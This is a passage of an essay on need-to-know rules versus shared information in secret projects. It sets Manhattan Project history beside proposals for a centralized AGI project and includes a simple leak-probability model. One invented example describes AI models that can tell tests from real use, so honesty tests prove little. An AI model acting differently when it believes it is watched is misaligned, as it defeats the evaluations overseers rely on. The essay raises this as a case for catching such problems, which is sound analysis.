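# Need-to-know rules and shared information in secret projects, from the Manhattan Project to AGI

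## What need-to-know rules do and what shared data is supposed to add

Under a need-to-know rule, people get only the information their own jobs require, however trustworthy they are. Governments apply the rule to military plans, intelligence and weapons research because spies and careless employees can give away only what they have seen. But people who see only their own part of the work can miss an error that anyone who saw two parts side by side would notice. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under General Leslie Groves's strict need-to-know rules, is the best-known case. The same trade-off now arises in plans for artificial intelligence.

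Several of those plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Private companies are competing to build one. Some writers would merge their efforts into a single project under government or international control. One possible reason to do so is that all the staff could see all the project's data and catch dangerous errors sooner. But the project would also hold secrets that foreign governments badly want. Protecting them would require need-to-know rules, which stop most staff from seeing most data, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

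### Who gets in and who sees what

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out US rules for classified information, put three conditions on access. An agency must find the person eligible, and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. The first two conditions determine who can do secret work at all, and so form a project's outer perimeter. The need-to-know condition limits what a person sees once inside.

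The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *need-to-know* as a determination that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out a lawful government function. A second definition there leaves the decision to an authorised holder of the information. The holder has to judge in advance what another person's job requires. This is easy enough for a routine task but much harder when the job is to find mistakes, because nobody knows which fact from another team will contradict their own until somebody has compared the two.

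A compartment is a body of information open only to people individually authorised for it. NIST calls compartments "nonhierarchical", unlike the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rank information by the damage its disclosure would do. Someone with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot see every Top Secret file. To see the files in a compartment, they must also be read in, which means being formally admitted to it. For the most sensitive work, the US government can create a special access program, which has stricter rules than the information's classification level normally requires. The 2009 order allowed such programs only where the threat to specific information was exceptional, and required agencies to keep the number of people with access "reasonably small".

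Under the opposite arrangement, unified access, everyone inside the outer perimeter may see all the project's information. A project can have a very strict perimeter and unified access, admitting few people and hiding nothing from them, or it can admit thousands and divide them into small cells. The official rules also limit secrecy. The same order directed agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who met the three conditions, and it forbade classifying anything to conceal inefficiency or administrative error. Access therefore depends heavily on how broadly the holder of a document interprets "need".

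### The argument from shared data

The case for pooling evidence is that warning signs about a new AI system may be weak and scattered. Suppose one company trains a model by a certain method and the model passes every test of honesty. A second company uses the same method and finds that its models can tell a test from real use. Neither company is alarmed by its own finding, but anyone who saw both would realise that the first company's tests prove very little. Competing firms keep such findings to themselves. In a single project with unified access, one person could put them together before the project trained a larger system by the same method.

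No one seems to have set out this argument step by step in print. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, comes closest in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Brundage proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which companies and countries would gradually merge their most advanced AI work. Brundage argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable system. New capabilities published by one company fairly often surprise people at the others, which suggests that the firms' knowledge is "only partially overlapping". In the merged effort, experts from each company would try to make the others' models misbehave, with "everyone checking everyone's homework".

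This is good evidence that firms hold different facts, but weaker evidence that combining those facts would expose dangers. The surprises Brundage mentions concern what models can do, and a firm may learn a rival's trick without learning anything about its risks. Letting outside experts attack a model also shares much less information than letting everyone read everything.

Other proposals would share even less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) would have the leaders of the main AI companies disclose their plans in confidence, and would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists "more sharing of ideas for safety" among the benefits of collaboration. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position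 on whether to centralise, but would give each line of safety research its own team and have the teams meet regularly to discuss results. Plans, ideas and results are things people already think are worth passing on. The odd finding in the invented case might never come up at a meeting, because the team that found it had no reason to think it mattered to anyone else.

Merging projects also has a drawback. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in March 2025, points out that rival firms have a motive to scrutinise each other's systems, and that a merger leaves fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. On this view, a merger gives checkers better access but less reason to look for faults. The note's list of the effects of centralising does not include pooled evidence.

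The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay of April 2025, also values having many people check the work, but it opposes secrecy altogether. It predicts that the first AGI will by default stay secret for months, known only to leadership, security staff and a few teams inside an internal silo. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. The essay would instead have the developer publish its safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use) and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. The weights would stay secure, but outsiders could see much of the evidence. The essay puts the gain at 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower. That range is an unsupported guess, but the direction is hard to dispute, because keeping the project secret from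 outsiders excludes far more potential checkers than any internal restriction does.

### Why a single project would need stricter secrecy

People who favour a single project generally want it to be very secure. Belfield (2025) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies could consolidate the largest training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) asks for closed-off facilities, an isolated network, clearances and strict access policies. Brundage wants the highest of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

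*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal. The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its scientists would work "on a compartmentalized basis", under background checks and monitoring of their private lives. The paper gives three reasons: the potential for misuse, the danger of an accidental leak, and the interest of malicious actors in what the consortium would produce. Safety research would need protection too, because a technique that gets the same performance from a smaller and more understandable model could, if it leaked, make the largest models much more powerful. So the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could limit innovation,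 and that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress.

Brundage's plan starts from sharing but meets the same difficulty. The merged project would combine what its members know, but if everyone in it knows all its algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how used to build AI systems), one defector can take them all to a rogue project outside. Brundage therefore suggests a trial of "segmenting" these insights to limit the "blast radius" of any single leaker, but admits that this could strain the project's culture and might make outside trust impossible.

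It may be possible to achieve both aims by dividing the material. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, are stored in files. Someone looking for errors needs to run tests on the model and read the results, but doesn't need to be able to copy those files, so locking up the weights hardly hinders the work. Algorithmic insights are harder to handle because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and hiding them also hides the explanation of how a system came to behave as it does. In the invented case above, only someone who knows that both companies used the same training method can see that the two findings conflict, and a segmented project would hide that kind of fact.

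Combining facts also makes a leak more damaging. Executive Order 13526 allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed an association that none revealed alone. A database built to help staff spot connections would contain many such associations, and a thief could use them as well as a safety researcher could.

Whether one project would be safer from theft than several is a separate question, and Forethought's analysis of it is the most careful of those discussed here. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for defence than any one of several projects, and closer ties to the US government, which can supply its best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so attackers may put more effort into stealing from it and may start earlier, before its defences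 are ready. Some kinds of exposure also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a merged project that expanded enough could offer more ways in than the separate projects did. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them. It does not claim to know which effect is larger, but it thinks the balance differs by attacker. Better defences would stop many weaker groups, whereas China has both the means and a strong reason to try harder. Overall, Forethought tentatively thinks centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

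### An illustration with ten compartments

In an example of this trade-off with invented numbers, a project divides 1,000 people equally among ten compartments, and an error comes to light only if one person sees two particular facts. If each fact is assigned to a compartment at random, both land in the same one 10% of the time, and with three facts this falls to 1%. With *k* compartments and *m* facts, the probability is 1/*k*^(*m*−1).

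Ten separate firms of 100 people each would give the same figures. By this measure, a merger that divides its staff into ten isolated compartments therefore gains nothing over ten firms that never communicate. Real firms do communicate, through publications and through staff who change employers, so strict compartments could even leave people knowing less about each other's work than before the merger.

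Now suppose that each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking everything they can see. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or 63% for 1,000 people and 9.5% for 100. Under unified access, there is a 63% chance that everything leaks. Under compartments, the chance that somebody leaks is still 63%, but any given compartment has only a 9.5% chance of leaking.

The project then adds five cross-cleared reviewers, who are allowed to see into every compartment to check the work. If each notices a given mismatch with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Their own leaks add about 0.5% to the risk of losing everything.

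| Arrangement | Someone can see both facts | Someone can see all three facts | A given compartment's contents leak | Everything leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified access | 100% | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| Ten compartments | 10% | 1% | 9.5% | almost never |
| Ten compartments and five reviewers | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.5% |

The reviewers seem worth the added risk, but that result depends much on the calculation's assumptions. It assumes that leaks are independent of one another, but a foreign intelligence service that broke into a network serving all ten compartments would get past the barriers between them in one operation. It also assumes that the staff stays at 1,000. If the merged project grew to 3,000, as Forethought's point about size suggests it might, the chance of at least one leak would rise to 95%.

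The assumption of random placement is also doubtful. Managers group related work together, so two facts that bear on each other should share a compartment more often than one time in ten. But some of the most important conflicts are likely to lie between the people who build a system and the people who test it, and it is natural to put those two groups in separate compartments.

The 83% figure is the most sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that the reviewers are independent, but five people with the same training may share the same blind spots. In the extreme case, the five catch no more than one would, and the figure drops to 30%. It also assumes that each reviewer has time to read everything that 1,000 people produce. If each can read only a random half of the material, a given reviewer has a one in four chance of reading both facts, and the five together catch the mismatch 32% of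 the time. If each can read only a tenth, they catch it 1.5% of the time.

Unified access has the same weakness, since people who are allowed to read a document may not read it, or may miss the error when they do. Suppose each of the 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of coming across both facts and noticing the conflict. Unified access then catches the error 63% of the time, well below the rate for five reviewers under the generous assumptions. To match that rate, each employee would need about a 0.18% chance of noticing the conflict while also doing his or her regular work.

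## How Groves divided information in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic project was already compartmentalized before Groves took charge. In June 1940 the government's Committee on Uranium became part of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body that copied the Army's and Navy's security rules because it expected to work mainly for them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, every NDRC subcommittee had to keep its information in strict compartments, classify sensitive material and get clearances for its employees. Another civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), took over the uranium work in November 1941 and changed little.

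### What the Army added

In the summer of 1942, the Army created the Manhattan District to run the project, and Groves took command that September. The District's regulations allowed people to have classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. A chemist who needed to know the purity of a sample, for instance, would not be entitled to know where it came from or what it was for.

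The regulations also required managers to divide employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job, and barred the teams from inspecting or discussing one another's work. So two people on different teams were not allowed to compare their results, even if they suspected a conflict.

The OSRD had applied compartments mainly to research, but the Army extended them to nearly everything the project did. It broke up the blueprints of production plants and distributed the parts so that no one person could learn much about the whole. Equipment orders prohibited firms from making and assembling an item in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, their managers had instructions to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could work out the purpose from the quantities. Most workers did not know exactly what their own plant made. At the electromagnetic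 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, officials gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process. That is arguably worse for catching errors than no explanation, since a worker who notices something odd will compare it with the wrong picture.

Groves described how this looked to an outsider in testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). The plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, ordered about a hundred times as much of a material as a normal plant would use in a year. The manufacturer protested that this was a waste of government money, asked why Hanford needed it, and was told to supply it. The order was correct, and Groves told the story to show how unusual the project's requirements were. But a supplier who had spotted a real mistake would probably have received the same answer.

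### The agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos

Laboratories that depended on each other could not work under a complete ban on sharing information, so the Army used written agreements that specified what each could tell the other and how. Sharing anything else required special permission from the district engineer or Groves.

Groves negotiated the most important of these agreements in June 1943 with Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the new bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Compton's scientists were working out how to produce plutonium. The three men agreed that information should pass between the laboratories only if it would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". Read literally, this rule would have stopped Chicago from sharing a measurement that helped only the bomb designers, which the three men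 can hardly have intended.

The agreement then listed what information the sites could and could not share. It excluded production piles (the reactors that would make plutonium), military weapons, and the time schedules of various developments. It named the people at each site who could exchange information through formal reports, secret correspondence, or visits and conferences. For the most sensitive matters, and wherever there was serious doubt, the only channel was a trip to Chicago by Oppenheimer or a specifically designated group leader.

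The ban on schedules is the hardest of these to defend. A laboratory designing a bomb has to know roughly when the plutonium and uranium will arrive, and how much, to decide which experiments to do first. Groves also kept production schedules out of the weekly colloquium at Los Alamos, though OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, describes them as vital to the laboratory. But the schedules were among the project's most valuable secrets, because a spy who knew them would have known when the United States would have a weapon.

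The negotiators said their main aim was to keep the exchange as rapid and effective as possible. Groves's scientific adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, thought the proposed rules were "perhaps not quite as liberal as may later prove warranted". Within weeks Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were worried that Los Alamos had too few links to other sites doing related work.

### Groves's defence

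In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made the project more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that their job was to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity.

That second argument may have mattered to Groves nearly as much as the risk of spies. In 1945 a senator asked him how long it would take to repeat the project from scratch with the knowledge already gained. Groves guessed two years, given complete authority and "freedom from interference by suggestions from lots of people". With such interference it might take five to ten, because somebody would always propose a better process and people would spend the time arguing about it. Dividing information limits this interference, because people can't suggest changes to parts of a project they can't see.

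Speed took priority over everything, including security. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told Groves to save even a single day if he could. The project therefore went ahead on incomplete science. Groves told the senators that his people had guessed whenever a guess was possible, even if they could not explain the result. Oppenheimer was cleared in July 1943 for the same reason. An Army counterintelligence officer had just reported that he might still be connected with the Communist Party, but Groves judged him essential. The project was therefore less strict about whom it admitted than about what each person could see once inside. This makes some sense, because a project in too much of a hurry to turn away doubtful people has more reason to limit what each of them can see. However, Oppenheimer was one of the people who saw the most.

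Groves's claim about efficiency is hard to accept as it stands. He had no measurements to support it, and he was defending his own policy nearly two decades later. A manager can also keep people on their own tasks without hiding everyone else's. Still, some critics came to accept the policy in part. The physicist James Franck said in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be, but that this had wasted talent and time. Edward Condon, another physicist, had left Los Alamos after a month, partly over the policy.

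British scientists who arrived in late 1942 were surprised that Groves intended to tighten the rules, since many of them thought the existing ones already made efficient work impossible. They also found that American officials used compartments as an excuse to withhold information from their British allies. Under a need-to-know rule, the holder of a secret can judge someone's need insufficient for reasons that have little to do with security or efficiency.

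### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, made the most specific charge. After the war he told a committee of Congress that compartments had kept people from realising the project could produce enough uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions most readily, to make bombs. Nobody had put two and two together, he said, "because the two two's were in a different compartment". He said the country could have had the uranium-235 eighteen months earlier.

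Szilard objected to withholding information within the project, and his charge describes the kind of error that shared data is supposed to prevent. He did not oppose secrecy itself. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he had assigned a patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty in the 1930s because that was the only way to keep it from becoming public.

Szilard did not date the delay, but the sequence of events narrows down when the failure could have happened. The two facts were probably how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how much of it a plant could separate from ordinary uranium, which is only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Neither fact means much without the other. If a bomb needs tons, separating the isotope is hopeless, but if it needs a few pounds, a large factory might manage it.

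| Date | What was known or decided | Who knew or decided it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | About a pound of uranium-235 might make a bomb, and separating that much looks feasible | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham, then British officials |
| April 1940 | Slow neutrons cause fission only in uranium-235 | The US uranium committee and its guests, including Szilard and Enrico Fermi |
| June 1940 | Compartments begin in the American uranium work | The NDRC |
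| July 1941 | A bomb needing about 25 pounds is possible in as little as two years | Britain's MAUD Committee |
| August and September 1941 | The British findings reach leading American scientists by word of mouth | Mark Oliphant, visiting from Britain |
| October 1941 | The United States will explore a bomb in earnest | President Roosevelt |
| September 1942 | Groves takes command | The Army |

A little over seventeen months passed between the committee meeting of April 1940 and Roosevelt's decision of October 1941, which is close to Szilard's figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it is difficult to find another period that fits. By September 1942 the country was already planning plants to separate uranium-235, so people must have realised by then that it was worth doing. If Szilard meant this period, the delay ended almost a year before Groves arrived. Szilard's complaints about secrecy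 also began before Groves took command. In a note, Szilard (1942) reminded Compton that a memorandum on the subject was already waiting for him on 3 September 1942.

The NDRC's compartments remain a possible cause of the missed discovery. At Columbia University, Fermi and Szilard were working on a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, while Harold Urey was an expert on separating isotopes. After June 1940 the reorganised uranium committee also excluded foreign-born scientists, so Fermi and Szilard were not on the body that brought the different lines of research together. In Birmingham, by contrast, Frisch and Peierls worked out in a few pages both how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how to separate it. These facts give some support to Szilard's account.

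Other causes probably account for more of the delay. The American effort was tiny. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 account republished by Atomic Archive, the first transfer of funds from the Army and Navy, recorded in February 1940, was $6,000. Much of the early work aimed at a slow chain reaction, which could produce power but not an efficient bomb. The encyclopedia site Knowledge (XXG) recounts that the British had also sent their findings to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, who locked them in a safe. This restricted access to the findings, but no rule prevented Briggs from acting on them.

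Realising the possibility eighteen months earlier would not have brought the bomb forward by eighteen months either. The United States was not at war in 1940, and Congress and the Army might well have refused the large amounts of money and materials that the separation plants needed. Szilard's example is better evidence against the civilian compartments of 1940 and 1941 than against the stricter ones that Groves built, but it is not conclusive against either.

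### Thermal diffusion

A clearer case of lost time, which did happen under Groves, involved a method of enriching uranium called liquid thermal diffusion. A liquid uranium compound fills the narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 tend to move toward the hot wall and rise, so slightly enriched liquid collects at the top. The physicist Philip Abelson developed the method for the Navy, which hoped to use atomic power in submarines.

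Roosevelt had instructed that the bomb should be an Army program and that the Navy should have no part in its deliberations. Groves knew about the Navy's research on thermal diffusion, but OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* reports that he gave it no direct aid and had not kept up with its progress. Project officials had earlier concluded that a full thermal diffusion plant could not reach full production until early 1946, so they recommended only more research and preliminary engineering studies. Abelson continued the Navy's work separately and began building a larger pilot plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard in January 1944.

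By then both of the Army's main enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were in trouble. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, was producing too little, and the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was late. Abelson's process could quickly produce slightly enriched uranium, and Y-12 would produce more if it started with that material. In late April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves suggesting that Abelson's process be used to supply Y-12.

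Some of the information reached Los Alamos through a meeting in a theatre. In an interview in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson remembered being told to bring a summary of the project to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight in the evening. There he met William "Deak" Parsons, a naval officer who worked at Los Alamos. Groves and some advisers visited the Naval Research Laboratory soon afterwards. Groves had learned of the Navy's progress through someone who belonged to both organisations, not through official channels.

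Groves then moved very fast. Construction of the thermal diffusion plant, S-50, began at Oak Ridge in July 1944, with 2,142 columns copied from Abelson's design. Leaks in the plant limited its output to about 10 pounds of enriched material in October, but by June 1945 it was producing more than 12,000 pounds a month. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71 percent to between 0.85 and 0.89 percent, which was too low for a bomb, and the other plants enriched the uranium further.

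Feed at 0.86 percent contains about 21 percent more uranium-235 than natural uranium. By a rough calculation, Y-12 would have done six months' work in about five if it had received only this feed and its output had risen in proportion. A plant as leaky as S-50 was at first would have saved at most that one month. An earlier plant would also have needed its own supply of steam, which S-50 took from the K-25 powerhouse. The loss was probably a matter of weeks, but Groves had orders to save even single days.

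Groves admitted the mistake. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, he agreed with Oppenheimer that it had been a blunder and said the project had failed to consider thermal diffusion as one portion of the whole process. In his 1962 memoir, he wrote that if he had appreciated the method's possibilities, the project would have started on it much sooner and built a bigger and better plant, with an appreciable effect on the output of uranium-235 in June and July 1945.

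That diagnosis implies that poor judgement was partly to blame. The officials who turned thermal diffusion down had judged it as a rival to the other methods, and a reviewer with complete access could have made the same error. But stale information and Abelson's distance from the people running Y-12 made the error harder to correct. Oppenheimer's letter was also the kind of suggestion about a better process that Groves told the senators would have ruined the schedule.

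The barrier in this case was between two secret projects of the same government, not between two teams inside one project, so the case is evidence for merging separate efforts at least as much as it is evidence against compartments. A merger alone might not have been enough. If the Army had absorbed Abelson's group and put it in its own compartment, someone would still have had to be free to look into both that group's work and the work of the Army's existing teams.

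### The people who could see across

A few people were free to do so, Groves above all. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he described spending most of a day at the University of Chicago, then taking a train to San Francisco, Hanford or Los Alamos, and often stopping in Chicago again on the way back. He read reports on these journeys. He kept direct responsibility for Los Alamos and left Oak Ridge and general administration largely to his district engineer, Kenneth Nichols.

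Groves later testified that anyone who thought something would delay completion by a day or more had a duty to bypass all channels and telephone him directly. This sensible safeguard would have worked well for a late delivery or a quarrel between managers. It worked less well for errors that lay between compartments, because people could report only the delays they could recognize, and the rules limited how much of the project they understood.

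Groves seems to have recognised the problem in his own work. He testified that he read security files himself because a security officer would not know the significance of many things in the project. Scientists made the same argument about their own reading. Groves was also only one person, overseeing a workforce that reached 120,000 at its peak, not counting the employees of ordinary suppliers.

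In December 1942, Compton worried that poor exchange of data was delaying solutions to problems with the bomb. He suggested to the OSRD committee in charge of the uranium work that it might increase the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", who would in effect have been cross-cleared reviewers. The much narrower agreement of June 1943 authorised named people to exchange listed kinds of information through set channels, which helps when both sides already know what they want to ask. Tolman had a wider view as Groves's adviser, and was one of the experts Groves sent to assess Abelson's plant in 1944, but he could only advise.

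Groves applied the policy to the executive branch, the armed forces and Congress, and nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". This lasted until the project needed more money than the Army could find in its existing budget. Faced with a request for at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944, and a similar party briefed four senators in June. Most members of Congress voted the funds without knowing what they were for, so they were in no position to find fault with the project, though they had the power to stop it. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured Oak Ridge in May 1945, after one of them, Albert Engel, had heard rumours of waste and refused to approve the next request without more information.

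### Goldberg's reassessment

Most complaints about compartmentalization came from scientists, and so did much of the early history. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, noted that most secondary accounts portrayed Groves as a small-minded Army bureaucrat, a view the historian Stanley Goldberg rejected. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observed that histories had emphasized the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. Groves understood that their work was crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project.

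The project's spending supports this. Los Alamos cost about $60 million, roughly 3 percent of the project's total of just over $2 billion, while the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants together cost nearly $900 million. Groves told the senators that preparing the material had been the hard part, and that the date of the bomb had depended on when there was enough of it. He recalled that Los Alamos was ready to test a bomb only three days later than he had asked.

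Goldberg's point makes it harder to infer from the scientists' frustration that the rules delayed the bomb. A physicist who waited a month for a report from another site had a real grievance, but if the uranium was not going to arrive for a year, the wait may not have delayed the bomb. The rules could still have caused a delay in other ways. If material was the bottleneck, the most damaging failures to share information would be those that slowed enrichment, and the failure to share information about thermal diffusion was one of them.

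Nobody can say how much the rules harmed the project overall, because there was no second Manhattan Project with looser rules. Comparing the project before and after Groves took over does not help much, since the stricter compartments arrived together with the Army's money, construction firms and wartime priority, any of which could have hidden a slowdown. The British and German projects differed from the American one in resources, leadership and exposure to bombing. Los Alamos was more open internally than the rest of the project, but it also had a different task and an exceptional staff.

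The historical record is also lopsided. Historians know about thermal diffusion because Oppenheimer eventually noticed the connection and wrote to Groves, but if nobody ever compared two other related facts, no letter would record the missed connection. The benefits of compartmentalization are just as hard to measure. American investigators found no German espionage against the project during the war, but that could be because the compartments worked or because Germany never made a serious attempt. Soviet agents got through despite the compartments.

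## Open discussion inside the fence at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the main exception to Groves's rules. Its scientific staff could discuss almost all of the laboratory's work with one another, the closest the Manhattan Project came to unified access. In return, they accepted a very strict outer perimeter.

### The bargain

Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already worked on other war projects, and the experience had convinced them that blocking the flow of information inside a laboratory did harm. *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), describes them as "vigorously opposed to compartmentalization". The work also required unusual cooperation, because physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems that nobody could list in advance, and to finish by the time the plants delivered enough material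 for a bomb.

The Army insisted on security, so the solution was to allow free discussion inside the laboratory and impose harsher restrictions around it. This was one reason for choosing an isolated mesa in New Mexico in November 1942. Isolation made the laboratory hard for outsiders to reach and kept secrets from spreading through the staff's friends and former colleagues.

Groves had wanted to go further and put the scientists in uniform. In a 1965 interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, he said the idea came from his advisers' accounts of a First World War poison-gas project whose chemists had worked in uniform behind barbed wire. Oppenheimer was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher refused to join a military laboratory and said they would advise others to stay away. Groves gave way, though he kept the option of militarising the laboratory later. He also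 put Oppenheimer in charge of security policy inside it, so Army officers would not control what the scientists told each other.

Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos staff could not leave the local area or meet outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Censors began reading their mail in December 1943. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this followed a rumour that somebody was already opening letters in secret. Groves's investigation found nothing, and many of the staff then asked for official censorship.

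Formal clearances were slow, especially in the first months, which weakened the perimeter. In September 1943, officials therefore approved a plan to supplement clearances where necessary by having laboratory members vouch for one another's loyalty.

### Condon's resignation and the colloquium

The first serious dispute came within weeks of the laboratory's opening. Oppenheimer had chosen Edward Condon, who had directed research at Westinghouse, as deputy director. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, writes that Condon resigned on 26 April 1943 because he thought the security arrangements would prevent effective contact with the rest of the project. An encyclopedia article, *Edward Condon*, adds that Groves had objected to a discussion Oppenheimer held with Compton of the Chicago laboratory, and that Condon was upset with Oppenheimer for not standing up to Groves.

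Condon told Oppenheimer that the policy meant attempting a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". He found it morbidly depressing and thought he would be more use to the war effort at Westinghouse. In his letter he criticized "internal compartmentalization", but he may have meant barriers within the whole Manhattan Project, not only inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer's bargain did little about the barriers between sites, so it did not address Condon's main complaint.

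In May the laboratory began a weekly colloquium for its staff, at the suggestion of Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists. The Governing Board, made up of Oppenheimer, his division leaders and senior administrators, put Edward Teller in charge. According to the Department of Energy's *Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer hoped that weekly meetings and fairly free talk would recreate something of a university.

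Groves considered the colloquium a major security hazard. He had a point, because anyone who attended regularly would get a fairly complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins and colleagues admit this and say that providing such a picture was the colloquium's purpose.

Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. He also argued that people who understood the work would see why it had to stay secret, and so would guard it better. Little evidence supports the second claim. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Without a comparable figure for the other sites, it is impossible to tell whether Los Alamos did better or worse than they did.

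The Governing Board also asked Vannevar Bush, head of the OSRD, to obtain a letter from President Roosevelt to stress secrecy and raise morale. In the letter, dated 29 June 1943, Roosevelt urged every precaution for the project's security and thanked the scientists for accepting danger and personal sacrifice. Oppenheimer read it aloud at a colloquium in early July. It encouraged the staff but did not settle what information each of them was allowed to hear.

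Groves and Oppenheimer agreed that the colloquium would continue, but only for "staff members", defined as people with a scientific degree or equivalent training. The laboratory presumed that they could contribute to a general technical discussion or learn from one. Technicians, clerks and construction workers could not attend. At the door, a white badge identified those allowed in (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Security and Secrecy*, 2014).

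The rules for documents were generous but still a form of need-to-know. By June 1943 people could read a paper if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. A group leader could release a particular item, and a division leader could grant any cleared person general access with a written recommendation. The library kept a list of who had been given what. Scientists who knew the work therefore decided what someone needed, which made it much easier to judge need in advance, but a group leader still had to guess which papers from other groups might matter.

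### What stayed off limits

Groves barred the colloquium from discussing engineering details of the work at Chicago and Oak Ridge, or production schedules at any site. Speakers also left out some quantities and avoided topics of little scientific interest but great military value.

The ban on schedules caused the most trouble. Under the agreement with Chicago, only three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of when large amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium would be ready. The estimates that arrived in the summer of 1943 were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The Governing Board said that planning the work from them was impossible and that needless delays would certainly follow. It asked to station someone permanently at Oak Ridge. In November, Groves's side agreed only to let Oppenheimer visit the plants there. The problem eased in the spring of 1944, mainly because material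 had started to arrive and people could see how much there was.

Hawkins and colleagues do not say how much time the laboratory lost because of this. The loss may have been small if the bomb had to wait for material anyway. But the complaint came from the senior managers, who had the widest access at the laboratory, so free discussion inside the fence could not make up for a fact that Groves withheld.

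Designers of the bomb's mechanical parts needed reports on guns, armour and explosives from military agencies that were not supposed to know Los Alamos existed, so they used blind addresses and a Denver telephone number. Staff also blamed security for misunderstandings with outside machine shops.

Major Ralph Carlisle Smith, who ran the Los Alamos Patent Office, could see almost everything. He read scientists' daily records, inspected laboratories and attended meetings to write patent applications. Because his files described the whole project in fairly plain language, Oppenheimer and the security officer allowed only a few highly trusted people to work in the office, and for some time Smith had no assistants. He had the access a cross-cleared reviewer would need, but his job was to record inventions rather than to find mistakes.

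### How the plutonium problem emerged

The laboratory's worst technical crisis is a good test of how information moved. Los Alamos first planned to build both the uranium and the plutonium bomb as guns that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another, making a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. If a stray neutron started the reaction before the pieces came together, the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. To avoid this, the plutonium gun needed a speed of about 3,000 feet per second, near the limit of standard gun design.

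Plutonium emits alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of any light elements mixed with it. Chemists could deal with this by making the metal extremely pure, which meant keeping three of those elements below one part per million. But some nuclei also split without being hit by anything. This process, called spontaneous fission, releases neutrons too, and purification can't stop it.

Several lines of work led to the discovery that this would ruin the plutonium gun:

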